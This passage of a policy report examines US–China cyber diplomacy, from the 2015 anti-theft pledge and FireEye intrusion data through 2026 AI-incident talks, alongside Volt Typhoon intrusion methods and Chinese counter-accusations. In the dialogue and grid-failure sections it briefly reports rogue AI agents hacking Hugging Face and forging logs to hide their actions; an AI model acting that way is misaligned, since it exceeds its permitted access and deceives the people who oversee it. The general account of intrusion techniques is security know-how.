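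Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told PBS that the threat of sanctions had led China to negotiate. Two former American officials who took part in the talks told the Los Angeles Times much the same. These are American accounts, and officials who make a threat tend to believe it worked. But the timing supports them, because Meng came soon after the reports of sanctions.

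### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on compliance is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and found that they had broken into 262 networks between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these networks, 182 belonged to American organisations and 80 to victims in 25 other countries. FireEye counted a break-in when someone entered a victim's network from outside. Its data came from its investigations for clients and from its security products on their systems.

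FireEye published the monthly totals as a graph without figures, and people have read it differently. Adam Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports a fall from 60 in February 2013 to under 10 in May 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) gives a peak of just over 70 in September 2013 and 10 by September 2015. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. All three readings show a fall of more than 80 percent. The totals cover victims in every country, though people often quote them as attacks on the United States.

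They also can't be counts of new break-ins. Sixty a month would pass 262 within five months, so the graph must show every intrusion under way in a given month, counting one that lasted a year twelve times. The final months are less reliable because victims often discover an intruder late (the personnel agency took about a year), so FireEye would not yet have known about some intrusions active in spring 2016.

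Still, the decline was probably real. CrowdStrike, which has its own clients, told the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that Chinese hacking of American companies had dropped by more than 90 percent in a year and a half. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also said in 2016 that they were seeing less of it.

It was hard to tell whether the hacking that continued broke the pledge. FireEye listed ten cases of intrusions into companies in late 2015 and 2016. The targets included an American aerospace company, a healthcare organisation and several chip firms. In some cases the intruders gathered or packaged files, but FireEye did not report seeing the files leave the companies' networks. Two of the American companies hacked in 2016 had government contracts, and a FireEye analyst said in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that the hackers could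 have been after military or government information, which the pledge did not cover. A senior Obama administration official was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

### Did the pledge cause the fall?

The pledge cannot have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected that Beijing had arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

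Joseph Chua makes the best case that the pledge had some effect in a 2017 US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*. Chua found that the monthly numbers fell faster after the pledge and varied less. But a FireEye analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief, describes the same data as levelling off soon after the summit and says the pledge "locked in" an existing trend. The reduced variation is also weak evidence, because monthly counts that have fallen to a handful cannot vary much.

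The indictments fit the dates better, because the decline began within weeks of them. Xi's campaign against corruption in the military also fits better. Some PLA hackers seem to have been selling their services on the side. According to the 2014 indictment, one state-owned company had "hired" the accused unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Lewis told MIT Technology Review that China was complying because it wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption, and that compliance hurt individual companies and army units more than the country. Xi did not announce his reorganisation of the PLA's cyber forces, which is sometimes given as the cause, until 31 December 2015, so only the preparations for it could have mattered in 2014.

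The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Investigators had identified the PLA unit in 2013 partly because its members used the army's hacking infrastructure to log in to their own Facebook and Twitter accounts. A group that stopped making such mistakes could disappear from FireEye's data while continuing to steal. Other groups changed targets. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

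FireEye saw no coordinated change across the 72 groups. One group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, while another seems to have stopped attacking American organisations. If Xi had given a single order in September 2015, the groups should have changed their behaviour more uniformly, unless many of them didn't answer to him.

### The accusations return

In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded, after investigating Chinese trade practices, that Beijing had supported intrusions into American companies for over a decade, as Asia Times reported. President Trump's memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) listed cyber theft as the fourth finding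 against China and ordered action on tariffs. The State Department was more cautious, telling Inside Cybersecurity in July that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence. It noted the trade investigation's conclusion but did not comment on the specific allegations.

That November, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*, senior NSA official Rob Joyce said China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, although attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Bloomberg reported that he told the same audience China's behaviour had worsened "in the last year", which dates the change to around late 2017. Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied the next day that the accusations had no factual basis.

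In December 2018 U.S. prosecutors charged two members of the hacking group APT10 with stealing from companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* ties them to the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The department said China had broken the 2015 pact, according to DW's *US charges Chinese nationals with hacking* (2018). In 2020 it charged two more men, saying they had worked with state security officers in Guangdong and had also hacked for their own profit.

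In July 2021 the United States, Britain and other allies blamed hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security for the attack on Microsoft Exchange, software that runs organisations' email. The EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory, and Beijing rejected the accusation as groundless. Breaking into mail servers does not by itself breach the 2015 pledge, which bans theft only for certain purposes. Charges that the Justice Department unsealed the same day came closer to describing a breach, alleging that state security officers in Hainan province had overseen the theft of trade secrets from 2011 to 2018, partly to benefit Chinese companies. Washington announced no sanctions with the statements.

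Most of this evidence is accusations by one side. The accused hackers have mostly stayed out of reach of American courts, and the trade investigators were building a case for tariffs. Joyce is more persuasive because he volunteered a point in China's favour. It is hard to say how far the hacking recovered, since FireEye's series stops in May 2016.

### A broken promise, a lapsed bargain or a change of agency

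In *A New Old Threat*, written at the end of 2018, Adam Segal and Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations suggest that Beijing may never have meant to give up commercial spying. It may have planned to move the work from the PLA's easily detected hackers to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, and taken diplomatic credit for the lull during the transition.

The indictments partly support this. Prosecutors charged PLA officers in 2014, while the cases of 2018, 2020 and 2021 involved people linked to the Ministry of State Security. However, the APT10 hackers had allegedly been active since 2006 and the Hainan officers' campaign since 2011, so the ministry had its own hackers long before the pledge. It seems more likely that the PLA did less while the ministry carried on than that the PLA handed its work to the ministry. If the charges are true, some of China's commercial theft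 never stopped.

Segal and Laskai also suggest that China kept the bargain while it was worth keeping. In 2017 Robert Silvers, a former Homeland Security official, called such agreements "fragile" and said China might reconsider if it felt cornered on other issues. By 2018 China faced tariffs, limits on its investments and a campaign against its telecommunications companies. The United States had privately agreed in 2015 not to pursue sanctions but was now penalising China anyway, so Beijing had less to lose by hacking.

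The dates fit this theory only loosely. The period Joyce called "last year" began before the tariffs, though relations were already worsening. Washington also cited cyber theft as one reason for the tariffs, so hacking may have helped cause the trade war as well as resulted from it. Chinese officials were unlikely to confirm that they had resumed theft they denied ever committing. Beijing's intentions in 2015 are unknown, but the evidence suggests that it reduced a kind of theft it had its own reasons to restrain, never ended it, and felt less need to hold back once relations soured.

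### What carries over to an infrastructure pledge

The 2015 pledge, often cited as proof either that China will honour a cyber agreement or that it won't, was an easier promise to make than one about infrastructure would be. China had to give up thefts that, according to Lewis, mattered more to army units and companies than to the state, and the United States had to give up nothing. A ban on implants in power and water systems would require both countries to give up something of military value.

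The success of an infrastructure pledge would also be harder to recognise. FireEye could watch the number of intrusions fall from dozens to a handful. But if Lewis was right that neither country means to black out the other's cities in peacetime, there would be no such attacks either before or after the pledge. Both governments could claim full compliance from the first day while leaving their implants in place. The number of implants would be a better measure, but nobody outside the two governments can count them reliably.

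An agreement on infrastructure attacks should not copy the pledge's clause about intent. That clause required Washington to know what hackers did with stolen files, and FireEye admitted it often could not tell, for example when they took navigation software that both an airline supplier and an air force could use. Vish's rule against any presence in a water plant's controls does not require this knowledge.

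A new pledge would also have to bind the organisations that carry out the intrusions, including the PLA. China's Ministry of State Security took part in the dialogue that followed the 2015 pledge, but the PLA was not listed as a participant. That was already odd, since the United States had indicted PLA officers. Omitting the PLA from a pledge on infrastructure would be much worse, because CSIS attributes the Volt Typhoon intrusions to military hackers.

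The 2015 sanctions threat probably worked because it was specific and Beijing could get it withdrawn. By late 2018 the Trump administration was demanding an end to commercial hacking before it would begin to ease the trade war, so ending the hacking would not have been enough to lift the tariffs. The penalty for breaking an infrastructure pledge would need to stay separate from the rest of the relationship, imposed for a breach and lifted when the breach ends. Neither government has shown that it can do this, and in December 2025 the White House backed away from sanctions on the Ministry of State Security, reportedly to save a trade truce.

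## How have the two governments talked about cyberattacks since 2013?

Between 2013 and 2017, Washington and Beijing opened four official channels for discussing hacking, and by the end of 2018 all four had stopped meeting. The two governments resumed talks in 2024, this time on AI, and in September 2026 they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a line for reporting AI incidents. None of these channels has produced a promise not to attack infrastructure. Their history still matters to a restraint pledge, because a government that suspected a violation would need a way to raise it with someone able to respond.

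### Four channels, 2013 to 2018

The first channel was a working group of officials, which Bruce McConnell of the EastWest Institute, a US think tank, traces to Obama and Xi's meeting at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013. China suspended the group within a year, over the May 2014 US indictment of five PLA officers, and it produced no published agreement. The suspension let Beijing show its anger without giving up trade or money, but it also left the two governments without their channel for handling complaints about hacking when they had the most to complain about.

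The 2015 summit replaced the group with a dialogue between ministers. In *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, McConnell describes the American side as led by the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. He expected China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, to lead for Beijing. Instead, the minister of public security, Guo Shengkun, led the Chinese side. This probably helped, because his ministry runs the police and could investigate and arrest people.

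The dialogue's main task was to review the "timeliness and quality" of each side's answers to the other's requests for help. If American investigators traced an intrusion at the water utility to a rented server in Shanghai, they could ask the Chinese police to identify the renter or shut the server down. If the police didn't answer, officials could use a new hotline to press the request, and the ministers could discuss the case at their next meeting. McConnell noted that neither country had previously had much success getting such help from the other.

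The ministers met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. The first meeting fulfilled a promise to meet before the end of 2015, which McConnell had called the most measurable commitment in the package. The fixed date gave officials a reason to deal with outstanding requests before their ministers had to discuss them. In spring 2016, officials from both governments also held a tabletop exercise, in which they talked through hypothetical cases to learn how the other side would handle them.

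Some evidence suggests that Chinese police would act on American requests. Rollins and colleagues cite media reports that China arrested a handful of hackers at the US government's urging before Xi's visit. But those arrests came before the dialogue existed, when Obama was threatening sanctions, so they may be better evidence of the threat's effect than of the value of regular meetings.

The dialogue was badly suited to complaints about military hackers because the PLA was not a listed participant. Rollins and colleagues reported that observers worried the 2015 agreement might not reflect the PLA's intentions at all. Guo could arrest a criminal who had broken into a water plant, but if an army unit had done it, he could at best pass on the complaint.

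The third channel, a diplomat-led senior experts group on international norms, was closer to the subject of a restraint pledge. It was to discuss the UN experts' report, including the norm against damaging infrastructure. The group met in Washington in May 2016 and, as far as the public record shows, never again. The two governments therefore spent far less time discussing limits on their own hackers than how to catch criminals.

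After President Trump took office, he and Xi reorganized their countries' dialogues. A new law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue replaced the ministerial one and covered hacking, drugs, fugitives and the return of illegal migrants. Guo came to Washington for the first round in October 2017 and met the attorney general and the acting secretary of homeland security. Relations then worsened over trade, American officials began accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge, and no second round was held. Neither government publicly ended the dialogue, whereas China had publicly ended an earlier one in 2014.

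The ministerial dialogue was probably the most useful of the four because its members could act on complaints and knew when they would next have to meet. All four depended on the wider US–China relationship. The first ended because of a dispute, and the other three did not last through a change of president and a trade war.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks went badly, and no second round followed. Officials met in Geneva again that December and discussed the Volt Typhoon intrusions, but neither meeting produced a public commitment.

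By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos announcement had made AI-enabled hacking an issue for presidents. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry, she writes, that US firms would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed.

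Lee thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication. Her argument is more encouraging for a restraint pledge than most officials' public statements, because if she is right, China has a reason to want limits on how Americans use AI, as well as on how criminals use it. She adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably write rules and speed up deployment at the same time.

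The protocol was still under discussion when the summit ended. The new bodies the two presidents created were a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo wanted Washington to consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI, so that both countries could strengthen their critical infrastructure.

### What happened to cyberattacks on the September agenda

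In July 2026 the two governments announced AI talks without an agenda. That same month nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide their actions. By September, ways to curb AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American list of topics for Xi's visit to Washington, according to a Nikkei report relayed by TNW. Beijing wanted to use the visit to reopen discussion of export controls on advanced chips. The reports of both governments' aims relied on anonymous sources.

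The two sides also seem to have disagreed about how exposed China was. American delegates had warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, for protection against AI. One person familiar with the talks told Nikkei that the Chinese leadership appeared "overly confident" in the firewall. This fits poorly with Lee's account of a worried Beijing, although Chinese officials could easily be anxious about Mythos and prefer not to admit it to Americans.

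Reuters reported on 4 September that Bessent would lead an AI safety dialogue in mid-September, and a White House official denied that a meeting was planned. The talks took place anyway, a few days before the summit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to a report from China's state broadcaster carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and said follow-up would stay within that mechanism. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

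In those talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The presidents then agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but the published wording did not limit it to threats to national security. Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

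The American and Chinese accounts of the summit match closely on AI but differ on terminology and timing. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list of results, published in English in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese list says "in" November. Neither side's wording on the dialogue or the channel mentions cyberattacks, which were supposedly Washington's first priority three weeks earlier.

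Outside its eight numbered results, the Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The military memorandum and the AI incident channel are separate projects, and nothing published explains how they would relate to each other.

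American officials also made clear that they wanted the dialogue to stay limited. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His objection does not rule out a pledge by the two governments not to attack each other's power stations, which would hardly be global governance. But it suggests that any American official who proposed such a pledge would first have to argue for it at home.

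### Shenzhen, and the dialogue due in November

After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese social media account linked to the state broadcaster, set out what the November session might cover. Its post, which Wallstreetcn reprinted as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been too short in September and that the two sides would move on to specifics in November. The account proposes that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also calls for other countries to be heard, which is close to what Kratsios had rejected.

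Bessent described the channel less exactly in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

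Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported. Trump also said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

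The next day, Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, which concerned weapons in general. He told CNBC that the presidents agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne reported that in the same interview he spoke of "major military actions" and said no "major military operation" should start without a human. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

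The difference between "any" and "major" matters a good deal for hacking. Blacking out a city would surely be a major operation, but installing an implant in its pump controls might not be. If it isn't, an AI agent could install hundreds of implants without breaching the "major" version. Even the "any" version, like Rosen and Kraprayoon's ban read literally, would allow an attack that an officer approved.

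It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so Washington might count the presidents' conversation as the next exchange. But five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for November and reported no session. In that article, Gilad Abiri argues that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. No public list of results had appeared by early December.

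The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. The AI talks began inside the trade consultations, and the same people lead both, so the AI talks could also stall if the presidents fail to agree on tariffs in Miami.

### If the grid failed tonight

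Suppose the power goes out across several American states at 2 a.m. in January. Operators see circuit breakers opening without their command. They suspect an attack but can't yet rule out a software fault, and they don't know whether AI is involved.

American officials would first have to decide whether the channel covered their situation. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described it as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That would suit a Chinese company that knew it had lost control of an agent much better than American officials facing a blackout, who would be asking a question and could not say whose model was responsible, if any. To be useful to them, the channel would have to be open to a government that was only guessing at the cause.

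Whoever answered in Beijing would then need the authority to find out. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither a treasury secretary nor a vice premier who handles trade commands hackers. The 2015 hotline had a similar weakness, though it was at least meant to connect departments that investigated cybercrime. An official answering the new line would need to reach the PLA, the Ministry of State Security and China's AI companies within minutes, at any hour. If the two militaries had their own line by then, American officers might ask the PLA the same question and get a different answer. The two governments should decide beforehand which line to use first.

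Washington would learn little from a Chinese denial, since China would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one. An offer of practical help would be more useful. Chinese officials could disconnect the servers sending the commands, put a company's engineers on the phone or hand over logs. If the circuit breakers stopped opening after the servers went offline, American operators could see that for themselves. China could still be responsible, because a government that had started an attack could also stop it and blame a runaway AI agent. But power would be returning, and Washington would have less reason to retaliate before it knew more.

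The Americans would also have to decide how much to disclose. A detailed account would help Chinese engineers find a runaway agent, but it would also help a Chinese military hacker avoid detection. A short form agreed in advance would make the decision easier. It could list the time of the failure, the type of equipment, the internet addresses involved and the action requested, but leave out how American agencies got the information.

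The form would also need a deadline, because an answer after six hours is no use to a president who has to decide about retaliation after two. The governments could require an acknowledgement within, say, half an hour and a first factual reply within two hours, even if that reply was only that Chinese officials were still checking. Yuyuan Tantian's proposed agenda covers deadlines and content, so it is more practical on this point than anything Washington has published.

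If a Chinese grid failed instead, the US government would have to answer, and might find it just as hard. The American official on duty would need to ask Cyber Command, the intelligence agencies and several private AI companies whether any of them was responsible. An honest first answer could be wrong, because attackers can tamper with the evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face forged logs, so a company checking its records in the first hour might find nothing wrong and tell its government so.

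Both governments would need to rehearse this. They could model the rehearsal on the 2016 tabletop exercise, but it should also include military officers and AI companies, and should start with a failure whose cause no participant knows. They would also need a rule that neither side may suspend their communication line during a dispute. China closed the 2013 working group over criminal charges against five of its officers, and a blackout would anger both governments far more than those charges angered China.

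## What have the two countries done inside each other's networks?

As far as the public record shows, Chinese hackers have never caused a blackout in the United States, but American officials say the hackers have spent years putting themselves in a position to cause one. Beijing denies this and accuses American agencies of attacking Chinese infrastructure. Washington has published far more evidence for its accusations than Beijing has. Both governments would raise these accusations in any talks on a restraint pledge.

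### How Volt Typhoon gets in and stays

The fullest official account of Volt Typhoon is an American advisory of February 2024, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access*. CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian infrastructure, wrote it with the NSA and the FBI. The three agencies had confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam. In some networks, the intruders had kept their access for at least five years.

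The agencies describe a fairly regular routine. The hackers first study the target's network, its staff and its working habits. They then enter through an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, using a flaw the owner has not patched or sometimes a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet. Inside, they look for an administrator's password and use it to reach the domain controller, the server that controls who can log in to what. They copy its database of user names and scrambled passwords and probably crack the passwords on their own computers. They can then log in as employees. The agencies suspect that some of the hackers kept to office hours to avoid setting off alarms with logins at odd hours.

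The hackers leave few traces because they mostly use administrative tools already on the victim's computers, a practice known as living off the land. They also hide where they are connecting from by passing their traffic through other people's hijacked routers. Computer Weekly reported that most of the routers in one such network were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. In December 2023 an American court authorised an operation to delete the hackers' software from these routers.

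These methods make a pledge harder to draft. Volt Typhoon often keeps its access with just working passwords, so a promise to keep malicious software out of water systems would miss much of the problem. The confirmed break-ins were also mainly in office networks. The agencies concluded that the hackers meant to move from these into operational technology, and in one case they had already entered a control system and could have moved on to a second. Vish's rule against presence in systems with no espionage value would cover the control systems, but office networks hold files worth copying, and a government could claim that its hackers had come only for those.

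### One small utility

Nick Lawler manages the electricity and water department of Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. On a Friday in November 2023, a caller who said he was from the FBI told him that Chinese hackers had broken into the utility, one of about 200 victims, and asked him to click on a link. Lawler thought the call was a scam and phoned the FBI's local office, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade body. He still had doubts until federal agents arrived on Monday morning.

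Volt Typhoon hackers had been inside the Massachusetts utility's network since February, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. A contractor had failed to patch a firewall, and the network had no internal barriers, so anyone with an administrator's password could reach any part of it. The utility had recently begun installing sensors from the industrial security company Dragos, which detected the intruders moving between machines close to the operational technology.

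Federal investigators asked Lawler to leave the hackers in place for about another month to watch them. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch and isolated the important parts from each other. Investigators had found the hackers before they gained operational control, according to a *60 Minutes* report by CBS News. With that control, the hackers could have poisoned the town's water.

Littleton was a strange target because its utility generates no electricity and is not part of the bulk power grid, and the town is not a major supplier to the government or a military base. Tim Haugh, who ran the NSA and US Cyber Command until April 2025, told CBS News that the access offered no economic gain or intelligence. He thought China could use it only "in a crisis or a conflict".

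### Why investigators inferred sabotage

CISA, the NSA and the FBI reasoned similarly about the whole campaign, considering both the hackers' choice of targets and what they did after getting in. Volt Typhoon mostly went quiet and came back for fresh passwords, whereas a spy would normally keep taking documents. In one network it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. The agencies had "high confidence" that the purpose was to disrupt equipment later. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that Microsoft was more cautious in May 2023, when it concluded with "medium confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia.

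Dragos found that the hackers at the Littleton utility were after its operating procedures and data on the layout of its grid, which complicates the claim that they were not collecting information. This material would help someone plan a blackout but would be of little use to most other people, so the theft strengthens the case that the hackers were preparing for sabotage. But copying it is still espionage, and a pledge that exempted espionage would permit this part of the preparation.

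Agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined the advisory. Their support is diplomatically useful but adds less evidence than it seems to, because the assessment was based on what American agencies had seen at American victims. Dragos observed the hackers independently, but it sells the sensors it used. Nobody has published an order, a plan or any other direct evidence of the hackers' intent.

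### The intrusions continue

Deleting the software from the routers did not end the campaign. Black Lotus Labs, the research unit of the American telecommunications company Lumen, found that a related network called JDY kept running. By June 2026, JDY had more than 1,500 hijacked devices, which its operators used to search for exposed systems, especially US military ones (Paganini, 2026, *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*).

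In October the same researchers described a second network in Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026). Volt Typhoon kept changing the chain of hijacked devices it connected through, and used zero-days to enter management platforms, the software administrators use to control many devices at once. An intruder there may reach the whole organisation and its customers. Lumen said it had alerted hundreds of affected customers over three years. Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the group had infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. According to sources in DiMolfetta's *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026), Energy Department facilities and utilities were among those affected.

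Private companies and freelancers seem to do some of the work. In April 2026, agencies from ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Spain, issued a joint warning about these hidden networks (The Washington Times, 2026). The agencies had evidence that Chinese security companies built and maintained the networks, according to the copy published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. One company ran a network that infected more than 200,000 devices. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy, several groups may share a single network, which makes it harder to show which of them carried out an intrusion.

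In August the FBI, the NSA and a Cyber Command unit warned about another China-linked group, QTFY, which had targeted defence companies, telecommunications and local government. *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (gHale, 2026) reported that the group's members had traded malware in freelance hacking circles since 2018. That same week, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported that the US government had broken up a years-long campaign run through hijacked devices. A pledge that bound only soldiers and intelligence officers would leave Beijing free to use hackers like these, so the pledge would also need the UN norm's words "knowingly support", though they are hard to apply.

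### Salt Typhoon and the telephone networks

Salt Typhoon, the other well-known Chinese campaign, would probably not breach a pledge not to attack critical infrastructure. Its hackers entered several large American telephone companies and obtained senior officials' calls and text messages. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* notes that Washington regards Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation, but that Salt Typhoon resembles the United States' own spying. In March 2024, before the telephone intrusions became public, a speaker at a Cipher Brief conference described Chinese espionage in general as "sort of fair game".

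Salt Typhoon may nonetheless have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. An American president who signed a pledge that omitted Salt Typhoon would have to explain why to Congress.

The exemption for spying also has a technical weakness, because an intruder who controls a telephone company's equipment well enough to copy calls may be able to cut them off too. CISA and its partners warned in 2025 that Chinese state hackers were gaining long-term access to critical infrastructure around the world to feed an espionage system. The owners of those networks cannot know that the access will be used only for spying.

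The newest case may fall under the same exemption. American officials suspect that China-linked hackers used an AI-powered tool called ARTEX in recent intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, according to *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026). Government agencies are ordinary targets for espionage, and the CIA and the FBI do intelligence and counterintelligence work themselves.

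### What Chinese officials said in Geneva

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. According to its unnamed sources, the Chinese delegation linked years of network intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan. Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025) quotes a passage in which a former American official told the newspaper that the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission and a warning.

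Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the report "complete disinformation". In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), he goes directly from denying Volt Typhoon to warning that any American attempt to use Taiwan to contain China would fail. If Chinese diplomats said much the same in Geneva, the Americans may have mistaken a standard talking point for a confession, or they may have understood it correctly. There is no public transcript, so the meeting is much weaker evidence than what was found in the networks themselves. But if the Americans were right, Beijing sees the access as leverage over Taiwan and would want something substantial for giving it up.

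Lin also said China had complained to Washington about American cyberattacks on Chinese critical infrastructure and about US military cooperation with Taiwan in cyberspace.

### China's accusations

A year earlier, in April 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had published a report calling Volt Typhoon a swindle by American intelligence agencies aimed at Congress and taxpayers. The foreign ministry said in a briefing, relayed in HITB's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China*, that Volt Typhoon was really a ransomware gang known as "Dark Power". The ransomware claim fits the evidence badly, because a ransomware gang locks its victim's files and demands money, whereas the intruders in American utilities stayed quiet for years and are not known to have asked for any. Beijing is more convincing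 when it points out that American agencies have an interest in alarming Congress, but that does not explain what Dragos's sensors detected in Littleton.

The day after Lin's denial in April 2025, police in the northeastern city of Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list. They accused the three of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games that February and said the University of California and Virginia Tech had been involved, according to Chen, Master and Lee's *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. China's foreign ministry said the United States had attacked the Games' information system and critical infrastructure in Heilongjiang, the surrounding province. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025) described "grave harm" to the security of that infrastructure, which does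 not necessarily mean that a power station or bank stopped working. Like an American indictment, the wanted list names individuals but does not prove what they did.

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of stealing information from the devices of staff at the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time and supplies it to banks, power companies, telephone networks and the military. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry said the NSA had exploited flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service, and that damage to the centre's facilities could have disrupted communications, finance and electricity. The ministry said it had evidence but gave none in its post. Fortune reported that the US Embassy did not address the accusation in its reply and instead talked about Chinese hacking.

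As described, the theft from the phones was espionage. But the ministry stressed what an intruder might do next, much as American officials do with Volt Typhoon. The American argument is better supported, because CISA and its partners published the hackers' methods in enough detail for other defenders to look for them. But if the Chinese charge is true, American officials would have trouble arguing that a time service that power companies and banks depend on is a fair target while a small town's water plant is not.

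In August 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China described two more alleged American operations, routed through countries including Germany and Singapore. It also counted more than 600 attacks on important Chinese organisations in 2024. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the disclosure the latest evidence of American attacks (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks*, 2025). But the association attributed those 600 attacks to foreign "state-level" groups, without saying that all of them were American.

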